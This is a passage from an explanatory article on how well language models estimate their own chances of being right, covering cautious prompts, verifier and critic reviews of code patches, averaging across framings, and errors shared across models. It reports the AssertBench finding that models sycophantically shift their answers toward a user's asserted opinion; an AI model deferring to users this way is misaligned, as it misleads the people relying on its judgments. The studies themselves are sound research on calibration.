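The paper also reports a large advantage over repeats for Llama 3, but its figures for that model with reasoning are inconsistent. SteerConf's ECE on law questions is 0.033 in one table and 0.209 in another.

A method that only lowers confidence can overshoot. When Llama 3 answered without reasoning, SteerConf raised its ECE from 0.266 to 0.293 on StrategyQA and from 0.150 to 0.265 on business ethics. AUROC on the ethics questions also rose, from 0.423 to 0.629, so the scores ranked the answers better but were probably too low. For GPT-4 with reasoning, SteerConf raised ECE on dates (0.066 to 0.084) and ethics (0.061 to 0.093), where the model was already fairly well calibrated.

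SteerConf also uses its score to choose which of the five answers to report. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%, whereas a majority vote among the same five answers raised it to 66.8% with almost the same ECE. The scoring formula is probably better used without this selection step.

All three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3) are several generations old, and a newer model may respond differently to "be very cautious". A more recent comparison doesn't settle this. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) used SteerConf as a baseline for a method that reads a model's internal activations. In all 12 combinations of three small open models and four sets of questions, SteerConf had a worse ECE than an ordinary prompt with worked examples. However, Miao and colleagues seem to have picked one of the five prompts for each model and dataset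 and sampled it five times. If so, they tested repetition of a single framing.

### A reviewer told to verify and one told to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tested the other pair of instructions, to verify and to find bugs, on the programmer's problem of estimating whether a patch works.

The experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming jobs that require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote patches, and each model then reviewed its own patches in separate runs. The reviewer could read files, search the code and look at its history, but it could not run the tests. Reviewers instructed to act as verifiers estimated the probability that the patch was correct, while those instructed to act as critics had to look for edge cases, failures and gaps before giving an estimate.

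GPT's patches worked 35% of the time, Gemini's 22% and Claude's 27%. In the table, overconfidence is the average estimate minus this success rate.

| Model | Reviewer | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | verifier | +0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | critic | +0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | verifier | +0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
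| Gemini 3 Pro | critic | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | verifier | +0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | critic | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Critics were better calibrated than verifiers for every model. Verifiers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of working, while critics gave 45% of them that high a chance. Critic reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for verifier reviews. The critics' estimates were still poor. Always stating the model's success rate, without looking at the patches, would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than any reviewer in the table.

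A critic can catch errors that a verifier misses. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier in its search results. The verifier saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The critic followed the code further, noticed that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave 25%. The patch failed. Averaging the two reviews would have given 55%, which keeps only half of the critic's correction. On another failing patch, the verifier gave 92% and the critic, which found only minor concerns, gave 85%, so averaging would have helped little.

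### Did criticism lower the right estimates?

A critic can improve calibration simply by giving lower estimates for every patch. To check whether it also distinguished working patches from failing ones, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the critic's estimate from the verifier's for each patch, then compared the average reduction on patches that worked with the average on patches that failed.

| Model | Reduction on working patches | Reduction on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
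|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the critic lowered the estimates for good and bad patches almost equally, and AUROC didn't improve. Platt scaling of the verifier's estimates, which corrects them using past outcomes, gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the critic. That 0.01 is probably too low, because the paper doesn't mention testing the correction on separate patches. The correction also doesn't make the verifier much more useful, because with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly near the success rate of 35%. But a programmer with a record of outcomes could have used this simple correction to get any improvement in calibration that GPT's critic offered.

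For Gemini and Claude, the critic lowered the scores of failing patches more than those of working ones, as a useful critic should. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with only 22 to 27 working patches per model, the experiment could easily miss a real effect or exaggerate a small one. Claude's critic had an AUROC of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.76 that overlaps heavily with the verifier's interval of 0.42 to 0.67.

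The three models also agreed with one another less often as critics. When they estimated their chances before starting work, they all predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. As critics, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Any reduction in confidence would have produced some of this improvement in accuracy, because most patches fail and predictions of failure are therefore usually right.

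Estimates made partway through the work show more clearly that confidence can fall without becoming better at separating successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent watch each attempt and estimate the chance of success when the attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. For Claude, the average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21 between the first and last estimates, but AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. The estimates dropped slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

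The same thing happens outside programming. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) uses five prompt styles to test whether models can judge if one variable directly causes another. Asking one small model, Gemma-4-E4B-IT, to reason step by step lowered its ECE on three datasets without consistently raising its AUROC. No prompt style was best for every model and dataset.

### Averaging the two reviews

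Kaddour and colleagues do report an average of a different pair of estimates, the verifier's and one that the model made from the task description and code alone, before any patch existed. For GPT, the earlier estimates were too high by 0.35 and the verifier's by 0.39, and their average was too high by 0.37. Averaging two sets of estimates always averages their overconfidence in this way. The ECE of the average, 0.37, was also between those of the two estimates (0.35 and 0.42).

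Always taking the lower of the two estimates worked better, with an ECE of 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude. That policy suits a model that is nearly always too optimistic, but it would worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated one. The critic alone still had a lower ECE than any of these combinations for all three models.

Based on the figures for the verifier and critic, their average would have been too high by about 0.33 for GPT, 0.48 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude, which is worse than the critic alone in each case. ECE can't be smaller than this overall gap, so for GPT and Claude the average would certainly have had a worse ECE than the critic's 0.30 and 0.24.

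The average could still have had a better Brier score than the critic if the two reviews had often disagreed strongly, because averaging improves on the mean of their Brier scores by a quarter of their mean squared gap. For the average just to match the critic, the root-mean-square gap between the reviews would have had to be about 42 points for GPT, 45 for Claude and 53 for Gemini. The mean reduction from verifier to critic was only 13 to 15 points. Gaps of 60 points did occur, as with the library catalogue, but gaps that large would have had to be common.

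A programmer using one of these models would therefore do better to ask only for the critical review. Averaging would make more sense with a model that was too harsh as a critic by about as much as it was too generous as a verifier, but none of these three came close to that.

### Users who assert or deny a claim

Because of sycophancy, a user's stated opinion can work like an instruction. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) presented each of 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset to seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In one version the user claimed to know that the statement was correct, in another that it was incorrect, and in a neutral version the user didn't know. The model had to agree or disagree and give a probability that its answer was accurate.

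Most models followed the user to some extent. Compared with the neutral version, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35% when the user affirmed the statement and fell by nearly 30% when the user denied it. Averaging is supposed to cancel these opposite shifts. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose under both versions, so averaging its two framed answers would move it away from its neutral answer.

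For every model, calibration error was lowest when the user was right and highest when the user was wrong. The gap was about 68 points for o3-mini and 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The gap mostly measures deference, because every statement in the test is true. Suppose a model knows nothing and always agrees with the user at 90% confidence. Its calibration error would be 10 points when the user affirms the statement and 90 when the user denies it.

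Averaging would leave that imaginary model at 50% for every statement, the same result as for a model that answers "yes" to every claim and its negation. A model that gave 90% both times would average 90%, but it might also give 90% to a false statement. AssertBench contains no false statements, so a model that labeled everything true would get a perfect score, and the dataset can't show whether averaging improves calibration.

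The results give some support to treating a gap between framings as a sign of doubt. In neutral conversations, o3-mini's confidence averaged about 89% on statements where the user's opinion didn't change its verdict and 71% on those where it did. Six of the seven models showed a difference in this direction, though it was often small, and GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse. But an unchanged verdict was not necessarily correct, and six models kept the same verdict more often on statements they had misjudged in the neutral version than on those they had judged correctly.

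### Asking a model to argue against its first answer

No published study appears to have tested dialectical bootstrapping on a language model. Such a test would need to have the model argue against its first estimate, make a second, and average the two. It would also need a control in which the model simply estimated again.

The closest experiments each leave out part of the procedure. Jhang cites the human research, but the five-estimate format asks for all the numbers in one response and never tells the model to assume an error. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) has the model propose an answer, argue that it was wrong and that a different option is better, and then write a synthesis from which it takes its final answer. The method doesn't average the answers, so its result depends on how well the model judges its own two arguments. The paper warns that the first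 answer may be correct and the second step may produce a detailed case for a wrong one.

There is better evidence that thinking in opposites helps a model search. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a famous psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. The rule is that the numbers increase. People often guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and then test only examples that fit their guess, so they never find out that it is too narrow.

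In the version for models, the model gets three numbers, guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and is told whether they fit the rule. It has up to 45 turns. Under the "think in opposites" prompt, it has to pick a property of its last example and build a new one with the opposite property. After testing 8, 10, 12, for instance, it might try three odd numbers or three decreasing ones.

The prompt raised the share of rules discovered from 42% to 55% on average for six models that reason before answering, but only from 19% to 25% for five models that don't. Another prompt in the study, which asked models to track both the hidden rule and its complement, raised the reasoning models' share to 57% but reduced the others' to 13%. The benefit of an instruction to consider the opposite seems to depend on the model's ability to carry it out.

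Jhaveri and colleagues measured rule discovery, not probabilities. Their prompt led the models to new evidence, because every odd or decreasing example they tried got a true "yes" or "no". A patch reviewer usually lacks that advantage, and the critics in the programming experiment could only reread the code. A critic that could write and run a test for the suspected bug would be much more like the rule-seeking models, so its second estimate would deserve more weight than its first.

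The same study also trained Qwen3-8B on examples of its own thinking in opposites, then gave it hard mathematics problems, with up to five more tries after a wrong answer. The trained model eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the untrained version. The researchers told the model its last answer was wrong only when it was, whereas dialectical bootstrapping would tell a model to assume an error whether or not it had made one. Lee and Chowdhary's results suggest that this is risky, since a model that readily gives in to a user who denies a true statement might also abandon a good first estimate.

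## When every framing is wrong in the same direction

Suppose, as before, that a model has wrongly learned that a certain library function ignores capitalization. The programmer has 100 patches to a search page that rely on this function, and only 40 of them work. The model gives each patch a 90% chance of working when asked to confirm it and an 80% chance when asked to find bugs. The average, 85%, is further from the true rate of 40% than the bug-finding answer is. It also looks trustworthy, because the two answers nearly agree.

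### Where shared error comes from

A new prompt can change how a model uses what it has learned, but it doesn't add or correct knowledge. If the training data contained a mistake, the favourable and the critical review can both repeat it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which random errors would not produce.

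Shared error can also come from what the prompt leaves out. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched company filings for numerical limits set by loan agreements. Other models then read 220 of the filings in which all four systems had found no limit, and they found a limit in 16 of those filings. None of these misses happened because the systems overlooked a clause they had been shown. Similarly, if the programmer pastes in a patch without the file that calls it, both reviews will miss a bug that only shows up in that file. If both reviews rely on the same outdated web page, both can repeat its mistake.

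A third cause is a trained habit of sounding sure. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model can be well calibrated after its initial training but lose that calibration when developers train it further to be a helpful assistant. This habit can raise the model's stated confidence under every framing. Even the critics that Kaddour and colleagues told to look for bugs were 20 to 40 points too confident on average.

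Models can share tendencies that have nothing to do with facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models correlated at up to 0.35.

The remedy depends on the cause. Recalibration can correct general overconfidence, and giving the model the missing file can correct an answer that was wrong because the model hadn't seen it. A misconception may persist until the model sees documentation or a test result that contradicts it.

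### Why agreement can look like evidence

A model may give a patch an 80% chance of working under both framings because both answers rest on the same misconception. Their agreement then doesn't justify more confidence than one answer alone, as it would if two independent reviewers had each said 80%, but the programmer sees the same pair of numbers in either case.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show how much of this problem can be detected without knowing the right answers. They gave 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If a model accepts both claims, it must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without checking which is true. If it accepts only the false claim, it is still wrong, but its answers are consistent with each other.

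Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic based on two models' answers alone can measure how often both make this consistent mistake, because swapping which claim is true would leave every answer unchanged. After correcting for the models' tendency to say "yes", they found that 8% to 37% of the claims accepted by both models in a typical pair were false, depending on which of three datasets they used. From contradictions alone, they could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false.

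The same limit applies to numerical scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that an error shared by all judges produces little disagreement and can't be identified from the scores without an outside reference.

Models can agree with one another more than they agree with people who know the subject. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose students' mistakes in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels human raters had settled on.

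Even unanimous agreement among many models is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 99.99%. Changing the prompt hardly altered the effective number of votes, but the prompts tested were variants of one another, not opposed framings.

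### Polling one model, then several

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether asking more times makes answers more accurate when nobody can check them. They used five open models and four sets of yes-or-no questions:

- 100 factual questions from a dataset called BoolQ.
- 100 questions about common sense.
- 100 forecasts of events that happened after the models' training.
- 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

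Each model answered every question 25 times at a temperature of 1.0. For three of the models, the table lists the accuracy of a single answer, then the accuracy of the majority answer of the 25.

| Questions | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 74% → 80% | 80% → 80% | 70% → 70% |
| Common sense | 63% → 39% | 65% → 41% | 76% → 77% |
| Forecasts | 50% → 49% | 49% → 45% | 52% → 52% |
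| Expert | 10% → 12% | 12% → 9% | 21% → 20% |

Voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on factual questions by six points, though with only 100 questions this could be chance. In most other cases it made little difference. On the expert questions, the models did far worse than a coin toss. That exam includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so it is an especially hard test for any method that relies on agreement.

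The large drops on common sense are harder to explain. For GPT-OSS-120B, a single answer was right 65% of the time, but the majority answer was right on only 41% of questions. Even if every correct majority had been unanimous, about 40% of the votes on the other questions would have to be correct to average 65%. A model that is unanimous when right and closely divided when wrong would be unusual, so the two accuracy figures may not be fully comparable.

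More randomness didn't help, since raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Pooling 125 answers from all five models also gave no consistent improvement over a single answer, whether votes were counted equally or weighted by stated confidence.

These results measure accuracy, not calibration. If 15 of 25 answers are "yes" and the right answer is "no", the majority is wrong, but a forecast of 60% for "yes" has a better Brier score than a typical single vote. The study therefore leaves open whether averaging improves stated probabilities. It shows that repetition rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, and if all 25 answers are wrong, their average is wrong too.

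Voting is more likely to pick the correct answer when the wrong answers differ from one another. The correct answer can then win even if most votes are wrong, which it can't do if all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also collected 200 answers to each of 128 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. On MATH, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it made up 20% to 63%.

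### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some added noise.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined each error as the stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so any two models' errors on the same question include the same outcome. If two forecasters gave unrelated random probabilities, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, to events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

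The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", GPT-4o by 11.8 points on average, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. Averaging their estimates would leave an overestimate of 11 points.

Spiro also compared these errors with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, the models' forecasts were too high by 24.9 points and the humans' by 25.0. Across five topics, the two sets of errors correlated at 0.87, which suggests the models may have learned their optimism from human writing. But five topics is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of questions resolved after ChatGPT's release.

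*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, November 2026) found an even stronger common lean in stock recommendations. Zhang collected daily recommendations separately from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November. When all three models recommended buying or selling the same stock on the same day, they all chose "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall.

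Zhang counted a recommendation as correct if the stock moved the right way over about the next month. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model (60.1%). Three independent models of that accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

Again, the method explains part of the correlation, since three identical recommendations about one stock have to be right or wrong together. The figures may also leave out some disagreement. DeepSeek said "sell" in 27.5% of its recommendations, but the three models almost never disagreed on days when all of them made a recommendation. Zhang didn't count "hold" as a recommendation, so another model may have said "hold" on many of the days when DeepSeek said "sell", which would have excluded those days from the comparison.

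### From different models to different framings

Only part of this evidence comes from repeated answers by one model. The studies by Spiro and Zhang compare different models, and none of the studies in this section averages a single model's answers under opposed framings.

If models from different companies share errors, two framings of the same model probably share more, because they use the same learned knowledge. This is an inference with some indirect support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or architecture. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one method, errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families.

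The inference is stronger for some errors than for others. A model that lacks a fact lacks it under every framing, but an instruction to find bugs can change a model's tone more than switching to another company's model would. The instruction can also lead the model to open a file it would otherwise have ignored, as in the library catalogue example, and the two reviews are then based on different evidence.

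### Where averaging did help

The strongest argument for averaging comes from models that disagree. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those of Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra forecasting training differed more from Gemini's.

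The researchers tried every permitted way of averaging five forecasts per question. The best combination used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They then measured how much the score fell when they excluded one model and used the best combination without it. Always answering 50% scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Model left out | Points lost |
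|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it added the most because its forecasts were less like those of the other models. GPT-5 and Gemini could almost replace each other.

These gains are small and uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best combination on the same 113 questions, which tends to make it look better than it is, and they give no margins of error. They also allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so they didn't test the obvious alternative of asking the best model five times.

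Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested a larger group: fifteen models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They all received the same prompt and gave probabilities for statements based on questions from a prediction market. The main test used 94 questions that were settled after every model's training had ended.

| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |
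| Weighted combination (logistic regression) | 0.241 | 0.633 |

The plain average scored worse than a forecaster who always said 50%, who would have scored 0.25. The weighted combination, with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions, beat every individual model. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accuracy was almost uncorrelated with weight (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

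Much of this gain probably came from keeping forecasts closer to 50%. Douven found that a formula with only two models scored 0.243, nearly as well as the full combination. The formula subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and puts the result through a logistic curve. The difference can't be larger than 1, so the forecast always lies between 27% and 73%. Forecasting 50% on every question would have achieved most of the same improvement over the plain average. The higher AUROC suggests that the full combination also contained some real information, but 94 questions are too few to measure this precisely.

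Plain averaging did better on Douven's original set of 208 questions. The average of the ten models that ran on company servers scored 0.254, compared with 0.273 for the best single model. But many of those questions were settled before some of the models finished training, so those models could have learned the outcomes. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of the questions settled before its training ended and 51% of the later ones. This contamination also exaggerated the differences between models. The average of the five small models scored 35.8% worse than the average of the ten larger ones on the full set, but only 8.9% worse on the 94 newer questions.

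### Testing for shared error

To find out whether two framings share an error, the programmer needs patches with known outcomes. The patches should be newer than the model's training data, because a model that has seen the fix in training will look better than it is. They should include patches on which the two framings agree as well as those on which they disagree, because framings that share an error can agree on a wrong answer.

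A single outcome isn't enough to estimate the true probability that a patch works, so the programmer groups the patches and uses the share that worked in each group as the estimate. The groups should be based on something other than the model's answers, such as which part of the program a patch changes. Running each prompt several times on a few patches shows how much of the gap between framings is random noise.

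The table shows the model's typical answer to each prompt for an invented set of 400 patches, 100 for each part of a program. The last two columns use the share of patches that worked as the true probability.

| Part of program | Worked | Favourable | Critical | Neutral | Shared error | Framing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Reports | 70% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 5 points | 15 points |
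| Login | 20% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 15 points | 25 points |
| Search | 40% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 45 points | 5 points |

The search patches have the largest shared error and the smallest gap between framings. A programmer who trusted the model more when the two reviews agreed would trust it most on these patches. With 100 patches per group, the success rates are uncertain by 4 or 5 points, so chance could explain the 5-point error for reports but not the 45-point error for search.

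The favourable and critical answers fall on opposite sides of the success rate in three of the four groups, a bracketing rate of 75%. However, this rate does not measure the size of the errors. Search alone accounts for 89% of the squared error that remains after averaging.

The uncentred error correlation κ is −0.88 for the first three groups, where the favourable answers are too high and the critical ones too low. Adding the search patches raises it to 0.44. When κ is 0.44, the average beats the critical answers only if the favourable answers' root-mean-square error is less than 1.35 times that of the critical answers. The actual ratio is 1.56, so the average does worse than the critical answers alone.

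The programmer can then compare the average with four alternatives:

- **One neutral answer** shows whether the average beats simply asking.
- **Two neutral answers, averaged,** show whether the gain comes from the framings or from asking twice.
- **The better single framing** shows whether the other framing only makes it worse.
- **One recalibrated neutral answer** shows whether past outcomes could correct the error more cheaply.

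Suppose each answer varies randomly around its typical value with a standard deviation of 10 points. The neutral answers are 17.5 points too high on average, so the simplest recalibration subtracts that amount from each. For a fair test, the programmer should estimate the correction from other patches, which the example assumes have the same average error. The table gives the expected Brier scores, first for all 400 patches and then for the 300 outside search, where the correction is 8.3 points.

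| Forecast | All patches | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable and critical, averaged | 0.254 | 0.190 |
| One neutral answer | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Two neutral answers, averaged | 0.256 | 0.193 |
| Critical answer alone | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| One neutral answer, recalibrated | 0.231 | 0.191 |
| Always the base rate | 0.249 | 0.246 |

Averaging the answers under opposed framings lowers the Brier score to 0.254, from 0.261 for one neutral answer. But averaging two neutral answers achieves most of that gain, and the critical answer alone does slightly better than the opposed-framing average. Recalibration does much better than all of them and needs only one answer per patch. Without the search patches, the opposed-framing average has the best score, though its lead over recalibration is negligible.

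Some of these differences are too small to establish with 400 patches. The scores of the average and the critical answer differ by 0.004, with a standard error of about 0.007, while the advantage of recalibration over the average is about two and a half times its standard error. The programmer can estimate these standard errors by repeatedly drawing random samples of the patches and recalculating the scores.

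Recalibration doesn't fix the misconception either. After subtracting 17.5 points, the typical forecast is 67.5% for search patches and 62.5% for display patches, even though display patches work twice as often. Now that the programmer knows where the error is, a separate correction for search patches would help. Putting the function's documentation in the prompt and repeating the test on new patches may be even better, since a model that reads that capitalization matters might find the bug under both framings.
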